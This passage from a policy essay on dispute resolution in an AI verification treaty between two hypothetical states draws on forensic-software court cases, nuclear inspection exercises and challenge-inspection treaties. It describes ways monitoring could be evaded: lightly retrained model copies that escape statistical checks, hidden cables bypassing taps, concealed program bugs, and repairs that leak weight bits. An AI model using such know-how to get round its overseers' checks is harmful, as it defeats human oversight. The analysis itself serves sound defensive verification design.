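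Cybergenetics offered to let the defence's expert read the code and take handwritten notes, but not run the code, according to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), which filed a brief supporting disclosure. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reported that the two sides could not agree on the protections, and that courts had until then always sided with the company.

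The appeals judges ordered access under a protective order. The Associated Press (2021) reported that anyone who broke such an order could face contempt charges or lose a licence. A defendant must first show a particular need, and judges should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how they can protect the company's secrets, and any other relevant facts. The judges distinguished whether a method is scientifically valid from whether the software carries it out correctly. No independent study had checked whether TrueAllele's software did so. A flawed treaty rule is likewise a different problem from a flawed program.

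The judges cited two other DNA programs in which reviewers had found faults. One was New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, which they said had been used in thousands of prosecutions before a 2017 review led to its withdrawal. The other was STRmix, whose developer then disputed some of the briefs' claims about it (STRmix (2021)). The judges also wrote that the review in *Chun* had found "significant source code errors", although the official summary of *Chun* reports few actual errors and describes the complaints about programming style as only stylistic or theoretical. A long list of defects can therefore mean little until someone shows which of them change a result, as an artificial record does.

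An AI agreement would avoid the main dispute in *Pickett* because both states would have a copy of the program that they could run. But the agreement would lack the court's means of protecting secrets, because no judge could punish a state for misusing what it learned.

The British Post Office's Horizon case shows what can happen when the accused must disprove a computer's result. Horizon was an accounting system that Fujitsu built for post office branches. From about 2000, the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran branches because Horizon showed money missing. In 2019, a High Court judge found that bugs in the system could create such shortfalls. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and found that the Post Office had known of serious doubts about Horizon. It also found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating each shortfall as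 a real loss and leaving the accused to show otherwise without the records they needed.

State A is in a better position than those branch managers because it has both the code and the records, so it seems fair to expect more from it. But State B should not be able to rely on a program merely because both states once signed it. The agreement could require State B to show that the program recently passed the joint test suite on the machines in use. State A would then have to produce a harmless record that the program fails. If it couldn't, the four fails would stand as evidence, though not as a finding that it had cheated.

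### Late claims and hidden bugs

A state under suspicion can use bug claims to gain time. If each claim suspended the consequences of a failed check for 60 days, three claims in a row would delay them by half a year, which may be long enough to finish a forbidden training run. The agreement could set a deadline for bug claims, require the state to submit all the bugs it knows of together, and keep routine checks running in the meantime. Later claims would still be admissible if they came with an artificial record that fails, but they would not suspend the consequences.

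A flat ban on repeated claims would go too far, because it could block a complaint that an ordered repair was never made. An order in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Chun* records that the Alcotest defendants went back to court in 2013. They reopened a settled question by again attacking the formula the court had approved in 2008 to adjust for the ageing of the machine's fuel cells. But they also complained that the state had still not made the software change for women over sixty that the court had ordered.

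Either state might also find a bug and keep quiet. If State A learns that the program passes forbidden work in some odd format, it can use the flaw to cheat. If State B learns that the program fails certain honest records, it can wait for one to appear and then accuse State A. State A might save such a bug to excuse a later failed check. Open code makes this easier, because each state can search a private copy for flaws. Cankaya expects an attacker to practise on replicas and to attempt only what has worked reliably there.

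Saving a known bug to use as an excuse does little to help a cheater if the states rerun failed records after each repair, since a forbidden record would fail again. Bugs that let cheating through are more dangerous, and the main defence against them is to recheck the stored records with each better version of the program. The states could also pay outsiders to look for flaws and keep a shared list of every bug reported. Fujitsu kept a log of known Horizon errors, but the branch managers' lawyers obtained it only during the litigation.

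### Repairs and old verdicts

After a repair, the states must decide what to do about verdicts from the faulty version. New Jersey could correct past results affected by the buffer overflow because the Alcotest's reports still gave accurate readings for every breath sample. The court ordered prosecutors to find all the reports with three samples and recalculate the results with a corrected formula.

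In 2018, the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that the Alcotest was unreliable if technicians had calibrated it without a thermometer whose readings were traceable to the national standard. This fault was harder to correct than the buffer overflow because no formula could replace the missing temperature check. A program's error in checking AI records should be correctable, as the buffer overflow was, but only while State A still has the records. The agreement should therefore require State A to keep them for longer than either side can challenge a verdict.

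Old fails are the easier half of the problem. State A will want them rerun, and State B loses nothing if the repaired program is sound. Whether an old pass should survive depends on what was wrong:

- If the code departed from its specification, the rule has not changed, and a record that now fails broke the rule at the time. The new result should count.
- If the states have reinterpreted the rule, State A could not have known the new meaning when it did the work. The new program should apply only to later records.
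- If the enclave ran an unapproved program, neither its passes nor its fails mean anything, and the states should check a fresh sample from the same period.

Rerunning old records also creates a new opportunity to steal secrets, because the changed program can reveal different information. Suppose State B hid a few lines in a repair that made the result for each record depend on one bit of State A's weights. State A's programmers might miss those lines before it approved the repair, and rerunning a year's 36,000 records could then leak up to 36,000 bits. If the enclave released only the number of old verdicts that changed, the leak would be at most about 15 bits, and the states could still see whether the repair had made a difference.

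## What more can be disclosed, and in what order?

State A will not reveal the design of its model, but it could still reveal smaller things about the four failed records. An agreement can order these disclosures in steps, starting with facts that would be almost worthless to a spy and ending with showing State B the record itself. The two states stop once they know what caused the failure.

The ladder below combines proposals from two sources, and no published design contains all of it. Baker and colleagues come closest, in an appendix on ambiguous findings. They would first ask the inspected party for clarification, then sample the suspicious site more heavily, then let the tests release more information. After that, people would read the records, starting with the inspected party's own staff and perhaps ending with the inspecting party reading the inspected party's code. Cankaya adds some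 specific outputs, such as the hashes of the records that broke a rule. The neutral expert and the exact order come from neither source.

| Disclosure | What State B learns | Who newly sees secret data | Causes it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which test failed | Whether the record was missing, the rerun differed or a rule was broken | Nobody | A misjudged rule, if the rerun differed. Rounding, log errors and hardware faults, if it matched. |
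| Commitments of the failing records | When and where the traffic passed a tap | Nobody | Unrelated accidents, if the records cluster. |
| Coarse facts, such as a batch size | A few entries from State A's log | Nobody | A suspected bug, if harmless records with the same entries pass. |
| Proof of a narrower statement | One more yes or no | Nobody | A completely different model. |
| Viewing by a cleared neutral expert | One answer from an agreed list | The expert | A program bug, a badly coded rule or a classifier's error. |
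| Sight of the record | The customer's text, and the weights if State A includes them | State B | With the text, a forbidden purpose. With the weights as well, nearly every cause. |

### Facts that cost a few bits

Naming the failed test is the most useful disclosure for the amount of information it reveals. With eight possible tests, it reveals three bits per record. If the rerun matched and the record then broke a rule, the two states can stop arguing about whether rounding or a faulty chip caused the failure. If the rerun differed, the enclave never checked the rules, so neither a badly coded rule nor an AI classifier's mistake caused the failure.

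Naming the failing records discloses more information, because picking out four of 3,000 takes about 42 bits. These bits are harmless unless somebody can influence which records fail. State B noted when each hash arrived and from which tap, so knowing which records failed lets it check whether all four came from one group of servers on one night. In the running example, State B already knows which records failed, because the enclave gives a verdict on each one.

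Coarse facts come from State A's own account of its work. Cankaya's manifest can have a public version with rough labels, such as "prompt completion" or "file download", and a private version with the details needed for a rerun. Those details differ in sensitivity. The type of chip and the software version reveal little about a model. The batch size hints at how well State A fills its chips, and the way State A splits a model across chips hints at the model's size. An agreement could have State A release these details one at a time, in that order.

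State B has reason to believe these facts only if State A committed to each log entry when it did the work. An entry such as a batch size is easy to recover by hashing likely values until one matches, so State A should mix a long random number into each hash and reveal that number along with the entry. Even then, State B learns only what State A logged at the time, which may differ from what State A ran.

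### Proving a narrower statement

Cankaya writes the statement behind a zero-knowledge proof as C(x, w) = y, where the computation C, the input x and the result y are public and w stays private. For a failed record, w would contain the weights, the customer's text and the log, x would be their hashes, and y would be "yes".

The failed check tested whether a rerun gives the recorded output. State A gains by proving something narrower, such as that the approved model would have chosen at least 95% of the tokens in the record. That claim hardly depends on the last digits of the model's calculations, so the whole-number arithmetic used in these proofs does little harm. Cankaya cites a model with 13 billion parameters whose perplexity (a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose only from 6.520 to 6.528 after conversion to whole numbers.

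State A would still face two obstacles. First, most such proofs make the model's architecture public. Cankaya mentions a newer system that hides the architecture behind a commitment and reveals only the model's approximate scale, but it works on convolutional networks, an older design used mainly for images. Second, some proof systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret parameters and must then destroy them, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Two rival states would struggle to agree on who should do that. Other systems avoid the setup, but their proofs are larger.

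The states could use the enclave to answer the same question today, without new cryptography. It already holds the weights during a check, so they would only need to approve a second program that compares tokens more loosely. With either method, a lightly altered copy of the approved model would be hard to detect. If State A had retrained the model slightly, for example to stop it refusing dangerous requests, the copy would still produce most of the same tokens. The statistical check by Karvonen and colleagues needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtle changes, so four answers of 500 tokens each, or 2,000 in total, may not be enough.

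### Letting people look

Some causes of a failed check can be identified only if a person reads the evidence. Baker and colleagues would start with the inspected party's most relevant employees, who may already have access under a whistleblower programme. This keeps the secrets inside State A, but State B has to rely on people who work for its rival.

A neutral expert whom both states have cleared to see secrets could come next. The expert would come from a country that both states accept, work inside State A's data centre, take nothing out and give one answer from an agreed list, such as "violation", "program error", "log error" or "cannot tell". The New Jersey judges in *Pickett* ordered something similar for secret code, although that expert worked for the defence and a court could punish a leak.

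Unlike State B, the expert could follow the agreed program line by line as it processes a failed record. That would test State A's claim that the fault depends on a hidden feature of its model. The expert could also decide whether a text was about fraud when the AI classifier gave different answers on different runs. But nobody can tell for certain which model wrote a text just by reading it, so the expert would also need to rerun the record.

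The main risk is that an expert who has studied a leading model's design cannot forget it. The risk is smaller in a dispute about the purpose of a text, because the expert doesn't need to see the model.

If State B sees the record, it can judge from the customer's text whether the purpose was forbidden, but it can't tell which model wrote the text. For that, it would have to run the weights, and protecting those is much of the reason for having an enclave. An agreement could reasonably end disclosure at the text and exclude the weights.

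### NuDiVe 2022: a dispute procedure that releases no data

Nuclear inspectors have rehearsed what to do when a secret measurement fails. In April 2022, Germany and France ran an exercise called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification) at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre. The exercise addressed how inspectors can be sure that a warhead has been destroyed if they cannot watch the dismantlement, according to the centre's *Focus on nuclear disarmament* (2022).

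Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* records that experts from 11 countries took part. One team played the hosts, officials of an invented nuclear power called Ipindovia, and another played international inspectors. A radioactive source stood in for about 50 grams of plutonium. The hosts did all the handling, while the inspectors watched in protective suits and told them which checks to carry out. The inspectors aimed to keep an unbroken chain of custody, meaning they could account for the warhead and its parts at every moment.

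The hosts used TRIS, Sandia's template system, to confirm that the warhead was the same object that inspectors had measured before. Universität Hamburg's *Supplement to the Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* contains the step-by-step instructions. TRIS first tests itself for tampering. The host then runs a check that produces hashes of its firmware (built-in software), and the inspector compares them with the agreed values. Only after that does TRIS measure the object and report whether it matches the template. A failed tamper test, a firmware mismatch and a "measurement not confirmed" all lead to the same dispute procedure, as do many other events, such as an unexpected radiation alarm. The procedure has three stages:

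- **On-site consultation.** Any inspector may object at any time, and the host halts the work if possible. The two team leaders look for a compromise, and the inspectors' leader decides whether the issue is resolved.
- **Off-site consultation.** The leaders continue in a meeting room. They may change the remaining procedures or add new ones.
- **Report.** The inspectors describe the issue in an appendix to their report, and the hosts add a comment with their own view. The issue then goes to a committee that the treaty has set up.

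None of these stages releases the measurement. After a "not confirmed" result, the committee would receive the same single bit that started the dispute and two opinions about it. The teams could agree to measure again, but they would get only another bit. During the exercise, the hosts did hand over one gamma-ray camera image, although the procedures did not provide for this. It showed the dismantlement room before the warhead arrived, so it contained no warhead secrets.

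The template matched, so nobody tested the procedure on a secret measurement. The inspection failed because of a plutonium container. The instructions required an electronic seal on it after the mock dismantlement, before it left the dismantlement room. The hosts wrongly believed the laptop for the seal had to stay in the equipment room, so they proposed moving the container there. A lone inspector agreed without consulting the team leader, although nobody had searched the equipment room for hidden material or exits. The laptop then malfunctioned, and the hosts brought in a second one that the inspectors had never checked.

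The two teams disagreed about what happened in that room. The hosts reported that one or two inspectors had always been within sight of the container. The inspectors reviewed the security footage and reported that the container had been left unattended for a while. They also saw a host lean over it while the inspector was busy with the seal. Then, by their account, the only camera with a view of the container went blank for about 20 minutes. The organisers reported that one of the room's two cameras failed and the other kept recording. By the time the inspectors noticed the problem, the container had left the building, so they could not ask for another measurement.

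The inspectors concluded that they could not rule out a diversion of plutonium. The hosts insisted that none could have taken place and asked for the treaty commission to evaluate the incident. Neither team named the dispute procedure in its report, but the disagreement followed its steps, with a complaint that evening, then conflicting reports and an appeal to the commission.

An earlier argument, over the number of inspectors, had ended better. The hosts wanted only one inspector per task, while the inspectors wanted a second, partly for safety and partly as a witness in case of a dispute. The teams agreed to a second inspector who could watch and give an opinion but not carry out checks.

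The four evaluators who observed the exercise wrote that the teams had handled their differences respectfully but had not resolved all of them to both sides' satisfaction. They attributed this partly to lack of time, and suspected that the teams may have been competing instead of trying to solve a real problem. They were more worried about a gap in the custody of TRIS. They warned that if someone had tampered with TRIS, all future disarmament could be fake, which would be far worse than losing the material from one warhead.

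### Why fix the order beforehand?

NuDiVe's organisers had deliberately allowed more flexibility than in a similar exercise in 2019, and an improvised change then made the inspectors lose confidence. The evaluators recommended that teams depart from the instructions only through a formal step announced to everyone. Improvised disclosure would be even riskier, because after a fail State A would offer whatever looked innocent and State B would ask for whatever was most valuable. The states also cannot add some steps later, because State A can prove an old batch size only if it committed to the number at the time.

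A fixed order also keeps the early steps out of public view. Open Nuclear Network (2024) looked at how members of the comprehensive test-ban treaty might clear up suspicions. Drawing on cases from the chemical and biological weapons conventions, it argued that building confidence behind the scenes is easier than resolving concerns in public. Formal consultation gives members a public platform, which is open to misuse unless they already agree on how to use it. If the enclave automatically reported which test failed, State B could learn this without accusing anyone.

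In NuDiVe, the inspectors could both raise a dispute and decide whether it was over. If State B had that power over disclosures, it could obtain every one of them by never being satisfied. A fairer rule would let State A take any step early, since the secrets are its own. State B could request the next step only by naming a possible cause of the failed check that the evidence had not yet ruled out and that the next step could rule out. If the two states disagreed about whether a request qualified, the third party that supplies the enclave's third computer could decide.

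If every fail leads to disclosure, State B has a reason to cause fails. Its own computer cannot produce a unanimous fail alone, so the states should begin the disclosure steps only after a unanimous fail. That computer can still prevent a verdict, and when it does, the states should repeat the check within the fault budget. They should also draw the sample with a random number that they generate jointly, so that State B cannot target a night when it knows State A was serving a particular customer.

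State B could still exploit a bug it has kept secret. A yearly cap on each step would limit what it could gain. Releasing the failed test and the batch size would reveal about 12 bits about an honest State A per failed check, or 43 bits in an average year. The steps involving the expert and the text would need a much tighter cap, perhaps one use a year.

### How long must State A keep the records?

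Most steps above the commitments need the record itself, along with the exact weights and software that produced it. Cankaya has the inspected party keep the plaintext "for as long as needed". But Baker and colleagues warn that stored prompts may include medical data or classified intelligence. Some AI companies already let customers opt out of storage. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the record for perhaps days, especially when a check finds no discrepancy. For comparison, Cankaya notes that until May 2026, American civilian agencies at the highest level of security logging had to keep full copies of their network traffic for 72 hours.

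Keeping records for only a few days would not be enough for State A, which faces monthly checks and disputes that can last much longer. Keeping them longer would cost relatively little. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month adds on the order of 0.01% to the cost of processing it. At their price of $90 for two terabytes, and assuming 10 kilobytes per request, a data centre with 100 million requests a day would need about $16,000 of disks to store a year's records. With 100 times as much traffic, the disks would cost about $1.6 million.

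Baker and colleagues propose several ways to store less. State B could use the hashes to choose a few records that State A must keep, without seeing their content, and State A could delete the rest. State B would have to choose after the work is done, because otherwise State A could adapt its work to the choice. Large customers could also keep their own logs and submit them on request. But Cankaya's design treats a missing record as a failed challenge, so in a dispute State A could fail because a customer was careless with its logs.

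Keeping some records longer than others would protect privacy while preserving evidence for long disputes. State A could keep the 3,000 sampled records for years and everything else for a month or two. If a check failed, State A would stop deleting all records from the same servers around the same time as the failed ones, because the states may need them for comparison.

### The batch sizes

The enclave's output shows that all four records failed at the rerun, which rules out a badly coded rule. State A then opens its commitments and releases the four batch sizes, which reveals at most 36 bits. All four records came from batches of 37 requests, and a check in the enclave shows that no other record in the month's sample did. The hash arrival times show that all four came from one group of servers on the same night.

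State A says the unusual batch size supports its explanation. State B points out that a single forbidden job that ran an unapproved model in batches of 37 would have left the same trace. The batch sizes make four separate accidents very unlikely, but both states' explanations remain possible.

The states next use the enclave to check whether the approved model would have chosen nearly all of the same tokens. It would have, so State A did not use a completely different model. The remaining explanations are a fault in the program or a lightly altered copy of the approved model, and 2,000 tokens are too few to tell which is right. Other records from the same night would supply more tokens, but State A has deleted them. The agreement required it to keep unsampled records for only 30 days, even after a failed check, and the two states had spent longer than that arguing about the program.

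## When should inspectors be sent in, and what could they settle?

The other records from that night are gone, so State B asks to send inspectors into the data centre. Everything the two states have learned so far came through the taps and the enclave. Inspectors need to visit to check that those devices were installed correctly and that nobody has tampered with them since.

### What inspectors can see for themselves

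A tap records only the cable it sits on. If State A ran one extra fibre out of the server hall, it could send forbidden work through it while every sampled record passed. Inspectors could find the fibre by tracing the cables from the racks to the wall and comparing them with the agreed plan. They could also check the seals on the taps and the enclave, and the serial numbers of the machines inside.

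Counting chips is just as simple. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors could start now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to show that the declared chips stay where they are. It argues more broadly that physical access can often replace technical tools that are still years away. Opening every server would take too long, but inspectors could open a random sample. If 5% of the servers had the wrong wiring, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

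Power use is a rougher check. Suppose State A declares 10,000 chips that draw at most 700 watts each, or 7 megawatts in total, and cooling and other equipment bring the site's total to about 9 megawatts. A meter reading of 13 megawatts would be hard to explain without undeclared chips. But 200 hidden chips would add only 0.14 megawatts, which extra cooling on a warm day could also add. Power readings also reveal little about what the chips are doing, and the same paper doubts that anyone could classify the work from such readings if a state were trying to deceive them.

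The commitments don't show whether State A kept records besides the logs it committed to. Inspectors can look for routine paperwork, such as shift rotas and maintenance tickets, and check it against the manifest. They can also interview technicians separately. The paper rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test a wide range of claims. But the technicians work for State A, and any who contradict it take a personal risk.

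A visit does little to settle a dispute about what an output means. An inspector can't tell by looking at a server which model it is running, or whether a compressed copy counts as the approved model.

Inspectors also arrive late, when the evidence may already be gone. A server overwrites its memory within moments, and a log can be deleted in a second. Nuclear inspectors in North Korea had an advantage in 1992, because plutonium retains physical evidence of past processing.

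### North Korea, 1992–93

In May 1992, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material under a new safeguards agreement, reporting that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors visited the nuclear centre at Yongbyon, used cloths to wipe surfaces inside the equipment, and had laboratories analyse the traces.

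Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so the ratio between the two shows when the plutonium was separated. The traces had different ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation.

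The declaration was therefore wrong, but the samples could not show by how much. The undeclared plutonium might have been grams or kilograms, and a bomb needs several kilograms. Inspectors could have determined the amount from the missing waste. American satellite photographs showed two places at Yongbyon that looked like undeclared waste stores, but North Korea said both were military sites unrelated to nuclear work.

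On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of the two sites. Safeguards agreements allow special inspections when the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency makes the request itself, so no government has to accuse another, but the inspectors still need the state's permission to enter. North Korea refused. On 25 February, after seeing the satellite photographs, the IAEA's board gave North Korea a month to comply.

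On 12 March, North Korea announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. On 1 April, the board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the United Nations Security Council. In May, the Council called on North Korea to honour its obligations but imposed no penalty. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

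The inspectors never saw the waste sites. In the spring of 1994, North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting the IAEA set aside selected rods, whose composition could have shown whether the country had replaced the fuel before. That October, the Agreed Framework with the United States froze the plutonium plants and postponed the disputed inspection until much of the work on two promised new reactors was complete. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

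The laboratory results left the IAEA in roughly State B's current position, able to demonstrate a mismatch but not its cause or scale. The IAEA had one advantage, because North Korea could not remove the evidence of its plutonium's age. The closest equivalent in an AI dispute is the set of hashes State B already holds, but those contain no record of work that bypassed the taps.

### Who can start an inspection, and who can stop it?

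Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, any member may demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control. An annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the timetable. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996) gives its members a similar right after a suspected nuclear explosion, but it is not yet in force because some required states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted an AI treaty with its own challenge clause, *Article X* on the site If Anyone Builds It.

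| | Chemical Weapons Convention | *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* | If Anyone Builds It (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an inspection | A request, unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours | At least 30 votes in the Executive Council, within 96 hours | A majority of the Executive Council |
| Speed | Access within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country | Arrival in the country within six days of the request | Access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection |
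| Length | 84 hours, longer only if the inspected state agrees | 60 days, with up to 70 more by majority vote | Not specified |
| Inspectors | Nobody from either state in the dispute | A team that the director-general designates | Officials whom both states have approved |
| Guard against misuse | The requesting state may have to pay | The requesting state may have to pay, and may lose its right to request or its council seat | At most 20 inspections a year in one party's territory |

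The first row matters most, because it decides what happens when council members do nothing. The chemical convention's council has 41 members and needs 31 votes to stop an inspection, so 11 members who abstain or stay away are enough to let it proceed. The test-ban council would have 51 members and need 30 votes to approve one, so 22 who abstain or stay away could block it. An accused state with a group of reluctant friends would much prefer the test-ban rule. (The two states in the dispute have no vote under either treaty.)

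The need for approval affects whether a visit happens more than when it happens. Under the test-ban treaty, staff begin preparing as soon as a request is in order, and inspectors must arrive within six days of the request even if the council takes its full 96 hours to decide. Chemical inspectors can land 12 hours after the inspected state hears of the request, but they may then have to wait outside while the two sides argue over the boundary of the site. According to the American Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (2006), up to 108 hours can pass between the team's arrival and its entry to the site, and the inspection can end as late as 192 hours, or eight days, after arrival.

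Under the test-ban treaty, the council must approve an inspection before it begins. The inspectors report to the council within 25 days of approval, and the inspection continues unless a majority votes to stop it, so the accused state's supporters would have to win that vote to send the team home.

If visits go ahead by default, a rival could invent a suspicion to get a look around. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires the requesting state to explain its concern and the information behind it, and the convention's council may stop a request that is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The financial penalties are a weaker safeguard, because a state that had learned something valuable from a rival's data centre might think the bill worth paying. For an AI agreement, suspending that state's right to request inspections, as the test-ban treaty allows, seems a better penalty.

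The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, reported in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) that no member had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, so the right to request one has not been abused. Members had asked for ad hoc missions instead, in Syria, Britain and elsewhere. They have still accused each other of violations. Cuba, for example, has accused the United States of violating the convention at Guantanamo Bay.

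There are several possible explanations for twenty-eight years without a request. The threat of inspection may deter cheating, governments may dislike making a formal accusation, or they may fear that a clean report would clear a guilty state that had time to hide the evidence. Whatever the reason, the frivolous requests that an approval vote is meant to prevent have not come. This is only modestly reassuring for AI, because an inspector could learn far more of commercial and military value at an AI facility than at most chemical plants.

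When a right to inspect goes unused, states also tend to be unprepared for inspections. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the convention's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had provided no information on the radio frequencies a team could use.

### How much may the host hide?

Chemical inspectors have managed access, which means the inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have the inspectors choose a random share of the buildings to enter instead of entering them all. It may also restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present, which is a pass-or-fail check. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the suspicion.

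Some of these rules would fail in a data centre. Logging off the computers would hide what the inspectors came to check. The convention also lets inspectors check goods vehicles that leave the site, but not people or their private cars. That makes sense for tanks of nerve agent, but a large model's weights fit on a drive that someone could carry out in a pocket.

In December 2010, Britain and Norway held an exercise in Britain to test managed access with an unhelpful host. In their earlier exercises, both teams had been told to cooperate. This time, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification*, the planners described the British hosts as inexperienced, reactive and concerned above all with security. The Norwegian team, some of whom had worked as OPCW inspectors, had to understand how an invented weapons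 facility worked and try out seals for its containers.

The hosts would not release maps, allow satellite positioning on the site or say how they had built the containers. They limited each visit to 75 minutes and four inspectors, citing rules on explosives and radiation, though they also found small, short visits easier to control. They supplied and operated all the equipment so the inspectors could not take measurements in secret. Inspectors got notepads at the door, handed them back on leaving and received photocopies only after a security check.

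The inspectors then lost much of their time because they took "the facility" to mean the room with the container. The hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing, so the 75 minutes included getting changed.

The seals went better. Torland, the host state in the scenario, offered a selection, and the inspectors picked two sets at random. They took one set to a laboratory to take apart, and the hosts used the other on the container. A host who had tampered with the seals could not have known which ones the laboratory would examine. Two states could buy their network taps in the same way, with State B choosing some to dismantle and State A installing the rest. In the scenario, both sides still lost sight of the second set of seals at times between selection and installation.

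The inspectors completed their tasks but had little confidence in the results. They could not identify the routes a host might have used to smuggle material out. Without knowing how the containers were built or what the room was like, they also could not judge how easily a host might defeat the seals or fake a future radiation measurement. A data centre's cabling plan is equivalent to the maps the hosts withheld, and tracing cables would prove much less if State A kept the plan secret.

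A different exercise, held in Switzerland, avoided most of this secrecy by choosing a rule that inspectors could check without going near a weapon. On 8 March 2023, UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, and its partners held a mock inspection at a former air-defence site near Menzingen. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023) explains that the imagined agreement required states to remove all nuclear weapons from storage sites near the aircraft and missiles that would carry them, so the inspectors only had to confirm that no weapons were there. They used two types of radiation measurement to show that suspicious items were not nuclear, with satellite images for support.

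The exercise showed that the procedure was workable, though the Swiss army had no weapons to hide and good reason to cooperate. Podvig sees such visits mainly as a way for each side to judge how far the other cooperates, because inspections "rarely, if ever, uncover direct violations". The American-Russian missile treaties that he takes as models had no challenge inspections, and neither side tried to conceal sites that it should have declared.

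Negotiators of AI agreements could use the same approach of checking that something is absent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one limit they could check, on how fast data can move into and out of a group of, say, 128 chips. The chips could still exchange data quickly with each other, and the outside link would be fast enough to answer customers in text but too slow for the group to join others in a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the limit by examining the cables and switches, without reading any code. A breach would be a prohibited cable, which is far easier to settle on site than a dispute about four outputs.

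### What AI proposals say about inspectors

The draft treaty's clause is stricter than the Chemical Weapons Convention about the hours before inspectors enter. While the host prepares to admit the team, officials may keep the site under surveillance and search both people and vehicles leaving it. These searches could catch a drive carried out in a coat pocket but not a copy sent over the network, so someone would also have to monitor the cables.

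If both states must approve the inspectors, State A can reject suspected spies, but it could also stall by rejecting every name. The draft has the agency maintain lists of approved inspectors, which helps only if the states agree on the lists before a dispute.

The draft's cap of 20 visits a year is far above the numbers that Moscow and Washington discussed in 1963. The running example has 20 data centres and allows a visit only after one site fails three checks in a month. If every site were honest, this rule would trigger about 0.9 visits a year on average. If a single failed check were enough to trigger a visit, the 20 honest sites would fail about 72 checks a year and use up the cap in less than four months.

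Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, list human inspectors as one component of verification, but their main scheme relies on special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and one separate data centre, verified by both sides, that can run private computations. They assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI, that a treaty may have to cover even those uses, and that a state could train a large model across many small sites. Under those assumptions, visits could not be the main safeguard, because there would be too many sites and the most important ones would be too secret. People would still have to check that the hardware was in place and working.

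*Who Watches?*, a paper by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues from an April 2026 workshop of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, looks to past arms control agreements for guidance on who inspectors should work for. It covers 99 verification mechanisms from agreements concluded between 1959 and 2015. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements among more states, they did so in 53% of mechanisms, and an international body carried out the rest.

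International bodies carry out only 21% of all the mechanisms but 9 of the 13 that involve a challenge. About 43% of their mechanisms include one, compared with about 5% where states inspect each other. It would therefore be unusual for two states to write a challenge right into an AI agreement and carry out the inspections themselves. The numbers are small and describe what treaties allow, which can differ from what happens in practice. One reason for the pattern may be that a state finds it harder to dismiss international inspectors' findings as politically motivated, a point Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari make about international inspectors in general in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*

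Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't use their right to request challenge inspections under the chemical convention when the suspected violator is backed by a great power, so an AI treaty should not depend on somebody being willing to accuse. They propose that unusual readings from monitoring equipment trigger an inspection automatically. This would spare State B the accusation, but the inspections would be only as reliable as the readings. A bug in the agreed program could send inspectors to all 20 data centres in the same week. Counting incidents instead of records, as with the tolerance, and pausing the trigger when many sites fail together would avoid the worst of this.

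A permanent team would remove the need to request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Resident inspectors at a data centre could watch for chips arriving or leaving and check the seals every week, but they would be no better than short-term visitors at telling which model was running.

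Staffing such a team would be hard. The same authors put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI companies would most want to hire the inspectors best able to understand what they saw, and State A would worry about where those inspectors went next. The OPCW limits its inspectors' service to seven years and says this makes it hard to keep the necessary skills, although it has recently begun rehiring former inspectors.

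### State B's request

The agreement between State A and State B has no council, so the third party that supplies the enclave's third computer votes instead. Because it is the only voter, the default decides what happens if it stays out of the dispute. The two states chose the chemical convention's rule, so a visit goes ahead unless the third party objects within 12 hours. State B must also name something physical that inspectors could find and that would help explain the fails.

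State B's request names two things for inspectors to look for. The first is a hidden cable that bypasses the taps. The third party removes it from the request because the four records did pass through a tap, and a hidden cable would not make their reruns differ. Inspectors should check the cables on routine visits, which don't require suspicion. The second item, which the third party allows, is a difference between the servers that produced the four records and the servers State A declared.

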